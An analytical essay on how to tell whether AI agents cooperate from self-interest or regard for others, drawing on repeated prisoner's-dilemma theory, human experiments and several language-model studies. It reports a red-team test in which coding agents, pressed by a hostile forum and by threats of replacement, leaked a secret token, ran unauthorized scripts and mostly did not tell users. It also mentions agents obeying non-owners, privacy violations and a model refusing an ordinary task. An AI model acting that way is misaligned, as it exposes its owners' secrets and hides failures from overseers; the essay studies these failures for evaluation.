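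*Prudence* here means cooperating because it earns the agent more over the whole game. *Regard for others* means giving up points to help someone else or keep a promise. To tell them apart, a tester needs to know when prudence alone would make an agent cooperate.

### When cooperation pays

Let δ be the continuation probability. Against grim trigger, an agent that always cooperates can expect a total of

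3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

If it defects in the first round, it gets 5 points, and grim trigger then defects for ever, so the agent can get at most 1 point in each later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which means that δ must be at least 1/2.

Tit-for-tat forgives, which gives the agent another option. It can defect for 5 points, cooperate in the next round while tit-for-tat retaliates, and then defect again for another 5. This earns

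5 + 0 + 5δ² + 0 + … = 5 / (1 − δ²)

Always cooperating does at least as well as this only when 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, so δ must be at least 2/3. Tit-for-tat depends only on the agent's last move, so one of three plans is always best: cooperating every round, defecting every round, or alternating between the two. The table gives their expected totals.

| Plan | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.7 | δ = 0.9 |
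|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate, against either | 3.75 | 5.00 | 7.50 | 10.00 | 30.00 |
| Always defect, against either | 5.25 | 5.67 | 6.50 | 7.33 | 14.00 |
| Alternate, against tit-for-tat | 5.21 | 5.95 | 7.81 | 9.80 | 26.32 |

For other payoffs, the thresholds are (T − R) / (T − P) against grim trigger and (T − R) / (R − S) against tit-for-tat.

Between the two thresholds, a selfish agent that knows its counterpart's rule cooperates with grim trigger but alternates between defecting and cooperating against tit-for-tat. At δ = 0.6, an agent that cooperates with both gives up about 0.3 points a game against tit-for-tat, but the loss is small and the agent may not have thought of alternating. Below 1/2, cooperating with either punisher lowers the agent's score, so prudence can't explain it.

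An agent that doesn't know its counterpart's rule needs a higher continuation probability to make cooperation worthwhile. If it thinks grim trigger and always-defect are equally likely, starting with cooperation is worthwhile only when δ is at least 0.6, because it has a 50% chance of getting nothing in the first round.

### When the agent knows the last round

In a game of known length, backward induction leads two perfectly rational players to defect throughout if each is sure the other is rational, but a little doubt can make cooperation the better choice. Suppose an agent in a ten-round game thinks its counterpart is probably always-defect but may be grim trigger. The agent could cooperate until the counterpart defects, and defect in round ten regardless. This plan scores 32 points against grim trigger and 9 against always-defect, while constant defection scores 14 and 10. The plan gains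 18 points if the counterpart is grim trigger and loses 1 if it is always-defect, so its expected score is higher when the chance of grim trigger is above 1 in 19, or about 5 per cent. With n rounds, the chance must exceed 1 / (2n − 1).

The economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that early cooperation can be rational even if both players are selfish. In their model, the agent thinks there is a small chance that its counterpart is committed to tit-for-tat. If a selfish counterpart defected early, it would reveal that it is selfish, and the agent would have no reason to cooperate again. The counterpart therefore does better to imitate tit-for-tat while much of the game remains. The agent cooperates because it expects its cooperation to be returned, so in a long game both cooperate in most rounds. The upper limit on the number of rounds with a defection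 depends on the payoffs and on the probability that the counterpart is committed to tit-for-tat, but not on the length of the game.

Cooperation in the first nine rounds of a ten-round test is therefore weak evidence about motive, and the tenth round is much more informative. Many tests report only an average across rounds. In the audit by Ye and colleagues, two copies of GPT-5.2 with a prose persona cooperated in 98.2 per cent of their moves over ten rounds. Even if every defection came in round ten, they cooperated in 82 per cent of their moves in that round. This would be evidence of more than prudence only if the copies knew that the round was the last.

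### Removing the threat

A tester can remove the selfish reason to cooperate in several ways. In each of the following tests, a selfish agent will defect if it understands its situation, so when an agent cooperates, the tester has to check whether it understood.

| Test | Why cooperating doesn't pay | How a selfish agent might cooperate by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| One round with a stranger | There is no later round | It acts from habit, as if the two would meet again |
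| Known last round | There is no later round | It loses count of the rounds |
| Hidden defection | The counterpart can't tell whom to punish, or when | It doesn't believe that its move is hidden |
| Continuation probability below 1/2 | Punishment probably comes too late | It misjudges the odds |
| Counterpart that never punishes | Defection has no cost | It expects punishment anyway |

Hiding a defection works only if the agent is very unlikely to be caught. Suppose grim trigger notices each defection with probability d and otherwise believes that the agent cooperated. (The tester has to hide the points as well, since they would reveal the move.) Cooperating then pays when

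d ≥ (1 − δ) / δ

With δ = 0.9, a selfish agent cooperates if its chance of being caught each time it defects, d, is more than 11 per cent. It would still cooperate if the tester hid four defections in five. With δ = 0.7, the threshold rises to 43 per cent, so the agent would defect at that same level of secrecy. A tester can tell the agent the value of d, lower it step by step, and see whether cooperation stops near the calculated threshold.

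Replacing the punisher with always-cooperate isn't enough either, because the agent can't tell the two apart until it defects. At δ = 0.7, an agent that tries defecting gains 6.67 points over the rest of the game if its counterpart never punishes and loses 2.67 if its counterpart is grim trigger. A selfish agent should take the risk only if it thinks the chance that its counterpart never punishes is above 29 per cent. An agent that never defects may therefore just be cautious. The tester learns more by telling the agent the counterpart's rule, or by observing what the agent does after a defection goes unpunished.

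Defection in these tests doesn't prove that an agent lacks regard for others. An agent told to earn as many points as possible is following its instructions when it defects in the last round. To see how the agent acts when left to choose, a tester should also run the test without that instruction.

### Human motives in repeated games

Economists have studied the same question in people. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 15 papers in which a total of 2,415 people played prisoner's dilemmas for money. Most of the games continued with a known probability after each round, and the rest lasted one round. For each version, they calculated whether cooperating could earn more than defecting against grim trigger, and then examined players' first-round moves.

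| Game in the session | Cooperation where it couldn't pay (%) | Cooperation where it could pay (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| Seventh | 13.9 | 48.8 |

With experience, people gave up most of the cooperation that prudence couldn't justify and kept nearly all of the rest. Even so, only about half cooperated where it could benefit them, partly because they didn't know whether the other player would cooperate. Under a stricter threshold, which allows for an even chance that the other player always defects, cooperation rates in the seventh game were 16.1 per cent below the threshold and 55.9 per cent above it.

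Other experiments in the review looked at motives more directly. Reuben and Suetens let players make their move depend on whether the round was the last. Players cooperated more when it wasn't, and few cooperated in a last round even when they knew the other player had. Dreber and colleagues compared people's play with how much money they gave to a stranger in a separate task. Generous people cooperated more than others only where cooperation couldn't be profitable. Cooperation below the threshold therefore seems to give some information about regard for others, but cooperation above it gives little.

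However, people also cooperate below the threshold by mistake. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, had people play 24 games against a computer program and told them that it followed grim trigger. Players had no reason to be kind to the program and no doubt about its strategy. The payoffs put the threshold at a continuation probability of 1/2, and the study used six probabilities, four below the threshold and two above.

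First-round cooperation rose from 9.5 per cent at δ = 0.1 to 76 per cent at δ = 0.7, so people responded strongly to the odds. But they cooperated in 48 per cent of first rounds overall, compared with 33 per cent under the best policy. Even if everybody had cooperated at δ = 0.67, people must have cooperated in more than a quarter of the games where defecting was best to produce that average. After defecting, 52 per cent of players also cooperated at least once, which can never benefit them against grim trigger. People who did better on a test of careful reasoning made this mistake less often.

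### Confusion in public-goods games

Researchers have argued longest about confusion in the *public-goods game*. Each of N players starts with E points and puts some of them, c, into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor a, which is more than 1 but less than N, and divides it equally, so each player ends with

E − c + a × (sum of all contributions) / N

With four players and a factor of 1.6, each point a player contributes earns the group 1.6 points but returns only 0.4 to the contributor. In a single round, a selfish player therefore contributes nothing, whatever the others do. Yet many people contribute more when others contribute more, and economists often attribute this *conditional cooperation* to a sense of fairness.

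Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West challenged that explanation in 2016, when they found that people also cooperated conditionally with computers. Computers gain nothing from a contribution, so these people can't have been trying to treat their partners fairly. They may have wrongly believed that contributing would earn them more if the others contributed too.

Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, dispute another team's conclusion that confusion couldn't explain cooperation. That team modified and repeated the 2016 experiment, letting people continue only after they had answered a quiz on the incentives correctly. By its own measure, only 2.5 to 4 per cent then misunderstood the game. Strømland and colleagues reply that in the second of the team's two studies, 74 per cent of people still gave a wrong answer to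 the comprehension question from the 2016 experiment. They add that people contributed more when their partners did, even when those partners were computers. Evidently, people can work out the payoffs in a quiz without seeing that contributing nothing earns the most.

*Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* also plays down confusion. Only 2.8 per cent of its participants said they hadn't fully understood the task, excluding them didn't change the results, and contributions were clearly not random. But people who misunderstand a game often don't know it, and they may all make the same mistake, in which case their contributions wouldn't look random.

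Contributions in public-goods games usually fall as the game goes on, which could mean that disappointed cooperators are retaliating or that confused players are learning how to earn more. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) separated the two by varying whether players saw their own earnings or their partners' decisions, and found that learning mattered more.

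The dispute over how many people are confused isn't settled, but the computer partner is a useful control for tests of AI agents too. A tester can run the same game with a counterpart that the agent knows to be a simple program with nobody behind it. If the agent cooperates just as often below the threshold as it does with a person, regard for that person is a poor explanation. (The comparison assumes that the agent takes both games equally seriously.)

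### How soon the game ends

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied the probability that the game would continue in tournaments that mixed two language models with ten scripts, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. They used the usual payoffs, and in every prompt they gave the model the odds that the game would end and told it to maximise its total score. The tournaments started with two copies of each player. After each of five phases, strategies that had scored well got more copies and the others got fewer. The table gives the percentage of moves in which each model cooperated.

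| Model | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.75 | δ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63.1 | 47.3 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2 | 76.8 | 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.9 | 80.2 | not tested |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.6 | 87.1 | 95.7 |

The first two columns lie above both thresholds and the last lies below both. Gemini 2.5 Flash acted as a prudent player would, cooperating in most rounds when the future mattered and almost never when it didn't. A tester who had used only the long games would have found it nearly as cooperative as GPT-4o mini.

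The smaller drop between the first two columns is harder to interpret because Gemini 2.5 Flash faced more defectors in the δ = 0.75 tournament. The mix of players there never changed, whereas several of the less cooperative scripts died out in the long games. After both players cooperated in a round, Gemini cooperated again 99.2 per cent of the time in the long games and 98.1 per cent in the medium ones.

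GPT-4o mini cooperated in the short games although defecting would have earned it more points. Against grim trigger at δ = 0.25, for example, always cooperating earns 4 points on average and always defecting earns 5.33. GPT-4o mini retaliated in five cases after a counterpart had exploited it, and the reported rates imply that there were only six such cases. Payne and Alloui-Cros nevertheless describe its play as pure, unconditional cooperation. Three-quarters of the games ended after one round, so it usually had no chance to retaliate, which is probably part of why it cooperated more than in the longer games.

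GPT-4o mini's cooperation doesn't show that it cared about the other players. In one explanation, it mentioned the 75 per cent chance that the game would end, then said that cooperating "could foster trust" if the game continued. That motive is prudent but relies on a bad estimate of the odds, much like the mistakes people made against Duffy and colleagues' program. Gemini 2.5 Flash referred to the length of the game in 146 of its 148 classifiable short-game explanations. GPT-4o mini did so in three of ten, but ten explanations are too few for a firm comparison, and a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

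The short games also show how prudence can affect a population. Gemini 2.5 Flash grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, and GPT-4o mini died out. By the end, the only other survivor was a version of tit-for-tat that opens with a defection, so nearly every game earned its players 1 point a round. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once and used small models, most of which their developers have long since replaced, so the results are better evidence for varying δ than for any claim about current models.

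### Moral reasons and counterparts that never punish

Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, tested nine models against two scripts, always-cooperate and always-defect. Neither script punishes, although the models weren't told this. Nor were they told to maximise anything. Besides a neutral version, the researchers wrote three business scenarios in which defecting was also wrong:

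- In the privacy scenario, two rival AI companies choose whether to train their models on users' private data.
- In the production scenario, two makers of a household cleaner choose between a safe formula and a cheaper one that harms the environment.
- In the contract scenario, two partners have signed an agreement to report their earnings honestly and share them.

The table shows how often three of the models cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, as percentages averaged over five runs.

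| Scenario | Counterpart | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Always-cooperate | 38.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Neutral | Always-defect | 18.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Privacy | Always-cooperate | 100.0 | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| Privacy | Always-defect | 25.0 | 75.0 | 1.7 |
| Production | Always-cooperate | 95.0 | 61.7 | 0.0 |
| Production | Always-defect | 36.7 | 80.0 | 1.7 |
| Contract | Always-cooperate | 83.3 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
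| Contract | Always-defect | 10.0 | 6.7 | 1.7 |

In the neutral game, GPT-4o never cooperated with a counterpart that always cooperates, but it always did when it had signed a contract. Fear of punishment probably doesn't explain the difference, since the counterpart behaved the same way in both cases. Against a counterpart that always defects, GPT-4o mostly broke the contract but still protected users' privacy in 75 per cent of rounds. This may be because breaking the contract hurt a partner who had cheated it, while violating privacy would have hurt users who had done nothing.

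But GPT-4o protected privacy less often when its rival also protected it. It did so in 40 per cent of rounds on average, and given the spread that Backmann and colleagues report, it must have protected privacy in every round of two runs and in no round of the other three. If it violated privacy at the start, nothing happened to make it stop. Five runs are too few to tell whether it really behaves worse with such a rival.

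Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behaviour depended heavily on the cost. Some runs included a rule that a company would go out of business if its profit fell below a certain level. With that rule, Claude's cooperation with an honest rival fell from 100 to 1.7 per cent in the privacy scenario, but only from 83.3 to 68.3 per cent in the contract scenario.

DeepSeek-R1 seems entirely selfish in the table, but its behavior also depended on the type of game. In a public-goods version of the contract, it shared all its earnings with a partner who did the same. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the prisoner's dilemma may make defection look more acceptable because it spells out both options and their results. A tester who used only one of the two games would have misjudged how DeepSeek-R1 treats contracts.

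Rewording the prompts changed cooperation by only 1.8 percentage points on average. This is limited evidence that wording doesn't matter, because the check covered only two models in two situations, and in three of the four combinations the original cooperation rate was either 100 or 1.7 per cent. Those rates had little or no room to move in one direction, and a model that almost always makes the same choice may well be less sensitive to wording than one whose choices vary.

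### What the model believes about its counterpart

An agent that cooperates only out of prudence should defect once it concludes that nobody will punish it. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* tested for this change in 250 games of 30 rounds, 50 against each of five scripted opponents. The model was a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Its prompt gave a 70 per cent chance of another round and asked which action best served its long-run interest. With that chance of continuing, a prudent agent should cooperate with tit-for-tat, and with grim trigger if it hasn't yet defected against it, and should defect against the other three.

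Against always-cooperate, the model's estimated belief in the right answer averaged 65 per cent in the first ten rounds, 98 per cent in the next ten and 100 per cent in the last ten. Its probability of defecting also rose, from 60 to 92 and then 98 per cent. Within a single round's reasoning, the belief typically reached its final value 40 per cent of the way through the text, while the choice of move settled only at the very end.

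The agent seems to cooperate only under threat, but comparing this result with those from the other scripts makes that interpretation less certain. The next table gives the model's average probability of defecting when the researchers asked for a move before it began reasoning and after it finished.

| Counterpart | Before reasoning (%) | After reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 27 | 83 |
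| Always-defect | 34 | 94 |
| Random | 32 | 87 |
| Tit-for-tat | 29 | 65 |

Reasoning made the model much more likely to defect against all four counterparts, including tit-for-tat, where defecting was a mistake. Its defections against always-cooperate therefore came partly from a general tendency to defect, and not only from what it had learned about that counterpart. It did distinguish between counterparts to some extent, because in the last ten rounds its chance of defecting was 98 per cent against always-cooperate and 73 per cent against tit-for-tat. When it correctly identified tit-for-tat, it usually cooperated.

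The model often mistook tit-for-tat for always-defect. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the two strategies look identical in the ten-round history the model could see, so it needed to cooperate once to tell them apart. Doing so loses 1 point if the counterpart is always-defect. If it is tit-for-tat, restoring cooperation gains 3.67 points at δ = 0.7, so cooperating is worthwhile if the chance of tit-for-tat is above about 21 per cent. Failing to try was bad judgement, and it made the model look less cooperative than a competent selfish agent would.

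The experiment also used a technique that estimates which words the model's internal activity is leading towards, even if it never writes them. Words about punishment appeared more often against tit-for-tat and grim trigger than against always-cooperate or always-defect, as expected if the model was worried about retaliation. But they were most common against the random player, which doesn't retaliate. In about 70 per cent of rounds, such words appeared in this internal reading but not in the written reasoning, so a search of the text alone for signs of prudence would have missed them. The experiment didn't remove the idea of punishment to see whether the model then played differently, so it can't show that worry about punishment caused the cooperation.

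### When prudence is enough

Someone who runs a business may not care why an agent cooperates. Firms deal honestly with strangers because cheating would lose them customers and land them in court, and the experiments on people suggest that most cooperation in repeated games has a similar motive. A prudent agent is also easier to manage than a kind one, because its owner can work out what will keep it honest.

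Suppose an agent orders supplies every month, each order has a 95 per cent chance of being followed by another, and a supplier who catches the agent cheating stops cooperating for good. With the usual payoffs, the agent does better by being honest if its chance of being caught each time is more than about 5 per cent. An owner who can count on that chance of detection needs to test whether the agent understands its incentives, and can do so with games against tit-for-tat at several continuation probabilities. The DeepSeek model that mistook tit-for-tat for always-defect would fail this test.

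Not every owner would want an agent with more regard for others. GPT-4o mini lost points by cooperating in very short games, and its cooperation helped the players that exploited it. An agent that is generous with its owner's money would be a poor choice for haggling over a single purchase.

This argument holds only while the incentives remain. If the supplier in the example announces that next month's order will be the last, the agent gains nothing by being honest in that order, no matter how good the supplier is at catching cheats. An owner who relies on the agent's prudence should therefore test how it behaves when it knows an order is the last, and either accept the result or add a penalty that still applies after the contract ends.

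Prudence also doesn't protect people who aren't players in the game. In the privacy scenario, the users whose data the companies might misuse can't retaliate, and a rival that reciprocates responds only to how it is treated itself. If both companies violate privacy and the public never finds out, neither has a selfish reason to stop. An owner whose agent could do this kind of harm needs to test it in situations where the victim can't retaliate.

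## Whether tests with only hostile counterparts can show that an agent is safe

A company that fears fraud may test its purchasing agent only with counterparts that try to cheat it. An agent that refuses every offer would pass, because it never makes a deal in which it could be cheated. If the company tested only with honest suppliers, an agent that accepts every offer would look just as good. Either agent could cost the company a lot of money once it met the kind of counterpart the test left out.

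Some testers already guard against this. Jain and colleagues added harmless requests to their attacks. When a negotiation score counts failed deals, ruthless negotiators who drive most counterparts away score lower. Other researchers base their measures on both hostile and friendly games.

### Three measures from paired games

*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) uses three numbers to describe an agent. Let S₁(X, Y) be the average payoff of an agent playing strategy X against a counterpart playing Y, and let S₂(X, Y) be the counterpart's average payoff. C is the strategy of always cooperating, and D is the strategy of always defecting.

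Safety(X) = S₁(X, D) − S₁(D, D)

SelfMatch(X) = S₁(X, X)

IncentC(X) = S₂(X, C) − S₂(X, D)

Safety is how much less the agent earns against a defector than another defector would. SelfMatch is the agent's payoff with a copy of itself. If the agent reciprocates, SelfMatch also suggests how it would do with other reciprocators. IncentC is how much more a counterpart earns by always cooperating with the agent than by always defecting. In ten-round games with the usual payoffs, the basic strategies score as follows, in points per round.

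| Tested agent | Safety | SelfMatch | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 0.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Tit-for-tat | −0.1 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Grim trigger | −0.1 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | −0.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Always-cooperate | −1.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 |

Always-defect has the best possible Safety score, as it does for exploitability. SelfMatch alone can't distinguish between the other four. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates every second round against a defector, so its counterpart averages 3.0 a round whether it always cooperates or always defects.

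Lerer and Peysakhovich wanted to measure agents in games where no move is labelled "defect". In Coins, two players move around a small grid and get 1 point for every coin they pick up, but when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. In their version of the video game Pong, a player who scores gains 1 point and the other loses 2, so the pair do best if neither ever scores.

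Their own agent, amTFT (approximate Markov tit-for-tat), first learns a cooperative strategy and a selfish one. During a game, it estimates how much its counterpart has gained by departing from the cooperative strategy. Once the total passes a threshold, it plays selfishly just long enough to make the counterpart lose more than it gained, then cooperates again. The researchers compared it with a version of grim trigger that permanently switches to selfish play after the first move it didn't expect from a cooperator. The table gives average points per game.

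| Tested agent | Coins: Safety | Coins: SelfMatch | Coins: IncentC | Pong: Safety | Pong: SelfMatch | Pong: IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 0 | 2 | −58 | 0 | −7 | −19 |
| Grim trigger | 0 | 2 | −59 | 0 | −7 | −18 |
| amTFT | −16 | 63 | 33 | −1 | −2 | 2.5 |
| Always-cooperate | −58 | 68 | −41 | −18 | −1 | −14 |

In Coins, amTFT loses 16 points to a defector because it tries to cooperate again after each punishment, but it earns 61 more than always-defect when it plays a copy of itself.

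In Coins, grim trigger has a perfect Safety score but plays almost like always-defect, although it matched tit-for-tat on all three measures in the simple game. A cooperative player can often reach the same coin by different routes, and grim trigger treats every route except the one it expected as a defection. A test with only hostile counterparts would not reveal this problem, because retaliating against a real defector is justified.

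Lerer and Peysakhovich also ran a test similar to the search for an attacker that proponents of hostile testing recommend. They fixed one player's strategy in the game Coins and trained a new, selfish player against it. The new player learned to grab every coin when the fixed player always cooperated, but against amTFT it learned to cooperate, and both players earned more.

### Extortion

A counterpart can reciprocate and still profit at the agent's expense. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed this in 2012, in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. They proved that a player who remembers only the last round can choose its four cooperation probabilities so as to fix a relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the other player does. An *extortionate* strategy fixes this one:

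extortioner's average − 1 = χ × (agent's average − 1)

The 1 is the payoff for mutual defection, and χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. If χ is 3, the extortioner gains 3 points above the mutual-defection payoff for every point the agent gains above it.

One such strategy opens with a defection. After that, it cooperates with probability 9/13 if both players have just cooperated, with probability 7/13 if only the extortioner defected, and never if the agent defected. Against an agent that always cooperates, the extortioner ends up cooperating in 64 per cent of rounds, and the agent averages 1.91 points a round to the extortioner's 3.73. If the agent always defects, both get 1 point a round, so an agent that cares only about its own points does better by cooperating, even though the extortioner earns more.

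An AI agent might also learn to extort others, and a poorly chosen pair of tests would reward it. In ten-round games, one such extortioner averages 3.9 points against always-cooperate and 1.0 against always-defect, while tit-for-tat averages 3.0 and 0.9. The extortioner scores higher than tit-for-tat against both counterparts. But against tit-for-tat itself, it averages only 1.7, because the two soon get stuck in mutual defection.

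The agent scores 0 for Safety, 0.7 for IncentC and 1.0 for SelfMatch on Lerer and Peysakhovich's measures, so only its games against a copy of itself reveal a problem. A friendly counterpart must therefore be able to refuse unfair treatment, or the test can't distinguish a good partner from one that takes advantage.

Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski tested how people respond, in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014). They matched people with programs that were either extortionate or *generous*. A generous program reverses the relation, and takes the larger share of any shortfall from full cooperation:

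3 − program's average = χ × (3 − person's average)

The extortionate programs outscored the people they played. But people refused to cooperate fully with them, even though this lowered their own earnings, and the generous programs earned more than the extortionate ones. People lose relatively little by punishing an extortioner, since with a factor of 3 the program loses 3 points for each point they give up.

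### SODE

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, turned this experiment into a test of language models. Their four scripted opponents use extortionate and generous strategies, each in a mild form (a factor of 1.5) and a strong one (a factor of 3). Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each opponent. Two measures summarise its behaviour:

regime discrimination = cooperation rate with generous opponents − cooperation rate with extortionate ones

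cooperation drop = cooperation rate after both cooperated − cooperation rate after only the opponent defected

Tit-for-tat would score about 0.89 on the first measure and 1 on the second, while always-cooperate would score 0 on both. The table gives results for five small open-weight models. The first three are reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the other two are ordinary instruction-tuned models.

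| Model | Regime discrimination | Cooperation drop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (8B) | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small distilled version) | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Olmo 3 Think (7B) | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Jung and colleagues conclude that the instruction-tuned models show "passive compliance", which leaves them open to exploitation, and that the reasoning models think too much about the next round. Olmo doesn't fit this division, since it distinguished between opponents even less than Gemma did. A regime discrimination score near zero doesn't by itself show that a model is too trusting, because a model that always defects would also score 0. The tester needs the two cooperation rates as well as the difference between them.

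"Compliance" is also a doubtful description of Llama, which cooperated more with extortionate opponents than with generous ones, and more after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation. In another experiment, Jung and colleagues put five copies of a model in a group and told two of them to keep cooperating patiently. Compared with a group without patient members, the other three copies cooperated more often for Qwen (by 14 percentage points) and DeepSeek (12 points), but less often for Llama (12 points) and Gemma (9 points). A test with only hostile counterparts couldn't have shown that some models treat kinder partners worse.

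The two instruction-tuned models did distinguish between strangers when the prompt gave each stranger's public reputation. In single-round games, their cooperation rate was 37 points higher with high-reputation strangers than with low-reputation ones, compared with 53 points for the reasoning models. The instruction-tuned models seem to have had more trouble judging a counterpart from its moves than acting on a judgement they were given.

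The main measure has another problem, which we can see by calculating what simple strategies would earn against the four opponents over 30 rounds.

| Tested agent | Strong extortion | Mild extortion | Mild generosity | Strong generosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 55.0 | 73.4 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 32.5 | 39.7 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Always-defect | 30.0 | 30.0 | 50.3 | 69.3 |

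Jung and colleagues prompted the models to maximise their total score. Always-cooperate earns the highest total of the three, including against the extortioners, yet it scores zero for regime discrimination. A high discrimination score therefore shows that a model treats extortion much as people do, which the researchers set out to measure, but not that the model protects its owner's points.

An agent could benefit from refusing an extortioner that adapts. When the agent switches from always-cooperate to tit-for-tat, the strong extortioner's total falls from about 113 points to 37.5, so an extortioner that could change its terms would have good reason to offer better ones. The scripts in SODE never change their terms, so testing whether resistance benefits the agent would require an extortioner that can learn.

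Some of the resistance also came from a mistake. In one written explanation, Qwen assumed that the opponent would cooperate with a fixed probability p, calculated that defecting would earn 4p + 1 and cooperating 3p, and chose to defect. The calculation is correct for a single round, but it ignores how the opponent will react. An agent that reasons this way resists extortioners but also misses points it could earn by cooperating with generous partners.

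Jung and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt, reminding the model that the best move for one round may not give the highest total. Qwen's regime discrimination rose from 0.53 to 0.80. (In the paper's summary table, the 0.80 appears beside 0.29, the average for all three reasoning models, which makes the gain look nearly twice as large.) With the reminder, Qwen kept cooperating with generous opponents throughout the game. Its cooperation with extortionate opponents collapsed quickly with or without the reminder, so a test with only those opponents would have shown little improvement.

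### A hostile swarm and an ordinary forum

Games for points leave out the secrets and access rights that real agents hold. TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* describes a test that included them, which the American company AE Studio ran at an internal hackathon. Nine coding agents, each running on a different model, had to repair a faulty pricing service. Each held a secret token and had explicit instructions not to share it. They could also use a forum where 24 other agents offered the solution only to agents that first posted their token and ran an installation script.

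The agents posted the token in 15 per cent of 181 trials and ran the script in 24 per cent. With an ordinary help forum, the rates were 2 per cent and zero. The comparison is useful because if the agents had leaked the token just as often in the ordinary forum, the cause would have been carelessness with secrets, and protecting the agents from hostile groups wouldn't have helped much.

The agents were also more likely to run the script when the researchers told them that this was their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed: 34 per cent ran it, compared with 19 per cent otherwise. In a separate set of 49 runs, the task didn't mention the forum. Only some leftover notes could lead the agents to it, according to a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *AI Agents Security Risk* (2026). Still, 80 per cent opened the forum, three agents posted the token and five ran the script.

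Of the 43 agents that gave up the token, only eight told their users without being asked, although all 43 admitted it when asked directly. The published rates for the main trials imply about 27 agents that gave up the token, not 43, and about 43 that ran the script, not the reported 117. The higher counts presumably include other runs.

The average also hides large differences between models. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 accounted for most of the leaks, while GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request from the swarm in 50 trials. If those 50 are among the 181, the other models posted the token in about one trial in five.

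HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* adds that Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused the task, and that content filters cut short its trials and those of Gemini 3.8 Flash. An agent that refuses to start work leaks nothing, but it also leaves the pricing service unrepaired. To compare Claude Sonnet 5.5 with GPT-6.1-Sol, an owner would need to know how often each model finished the repair with honest help.

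Testers can also include both friendly and hostile people. Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* describes two weeks in which twenty AI researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts, files and a lasting memory, under both benign and adversarial conditions. Its eleven case studies include agents that obeyed people who weren't their owners. Such cases reveal kinds of failure that testers may not have thought of, but they don't show how common those failures are.

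### When one breach would be ruinous

A security manager might accept all this and still want only hostile tests, because a leaked token can expose every customer's data, which is much worse than losing a few deals. If the possible loss is large enough, the owner may need an agent that trusts nobody.

We can work out how large the loss has to be. Suppose a fraction h of counterparts are hostile, and a hostile counterpart causes a breach with probability b, at a cost of L. With an honest counterpart, the agent completes a deal with probability k and earns g. Its expected value per dealing is

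(1 − h) × k × g − h × b × L

An agent that refuses everybody earns nothing. Another agent might earn $100 from every honest deal, meet a hostile counterpart one time in a hundred, and give in to 15 per cent of those counterparts, as agents did with the token in AE Studio's test. It would be worth using only if a breach cost less than $66,000. Many breaches would cost more, so the security manager has a good argument against deploying it.

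The manager still has reason to run the friendly tests. An agent that refuses everybody is worth no more than no agent at all, and among agents that are equally hard to breach, the one with the higher k earns more. The manager can set a maximum breach rate, reject every agent that exceeds it, and rank the rest by how well they deal with honest counterparts. This puts avoiding ruin first and keeps a useless agent from winning.

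Hostile tests may also be too small to justify the manager's confidence. After 50 refusals in 50 trials, the 95 per cent interval for the breach rate extends to about 7 per cent. At that rate, the agent in the example would be worth using only if a breach cost less than about $141,000. If a breach would cost $10 million, the rate would have to be below 0.1 per cent. Showing that would take three or four thousand trials without a breach, against attackers as skilled as the real ones.

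When the stakes are that high, it is safer not to give the agent the secret. Diogo de Lucena, AE Studio's chief scientist, advises companies to assume that outsiders can get at anything a model can access, and to keep keys and private data somewhere else. An agent that doesn't hold the token can't reveal it to a hostile forum, so its owner can let the agent accept help from strangers without risking the token.

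### Mistaking a conflict of orders for an attack

The security manager assumes that distrust does no harm beyond lost deals. But an agent that controls a computer system can do more than refuse to deal with a counterpart it believes is an attacker.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which no agent was hostile at the start. Three copies of the same Claude model had instructions to rewrite a Python program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. None knew that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

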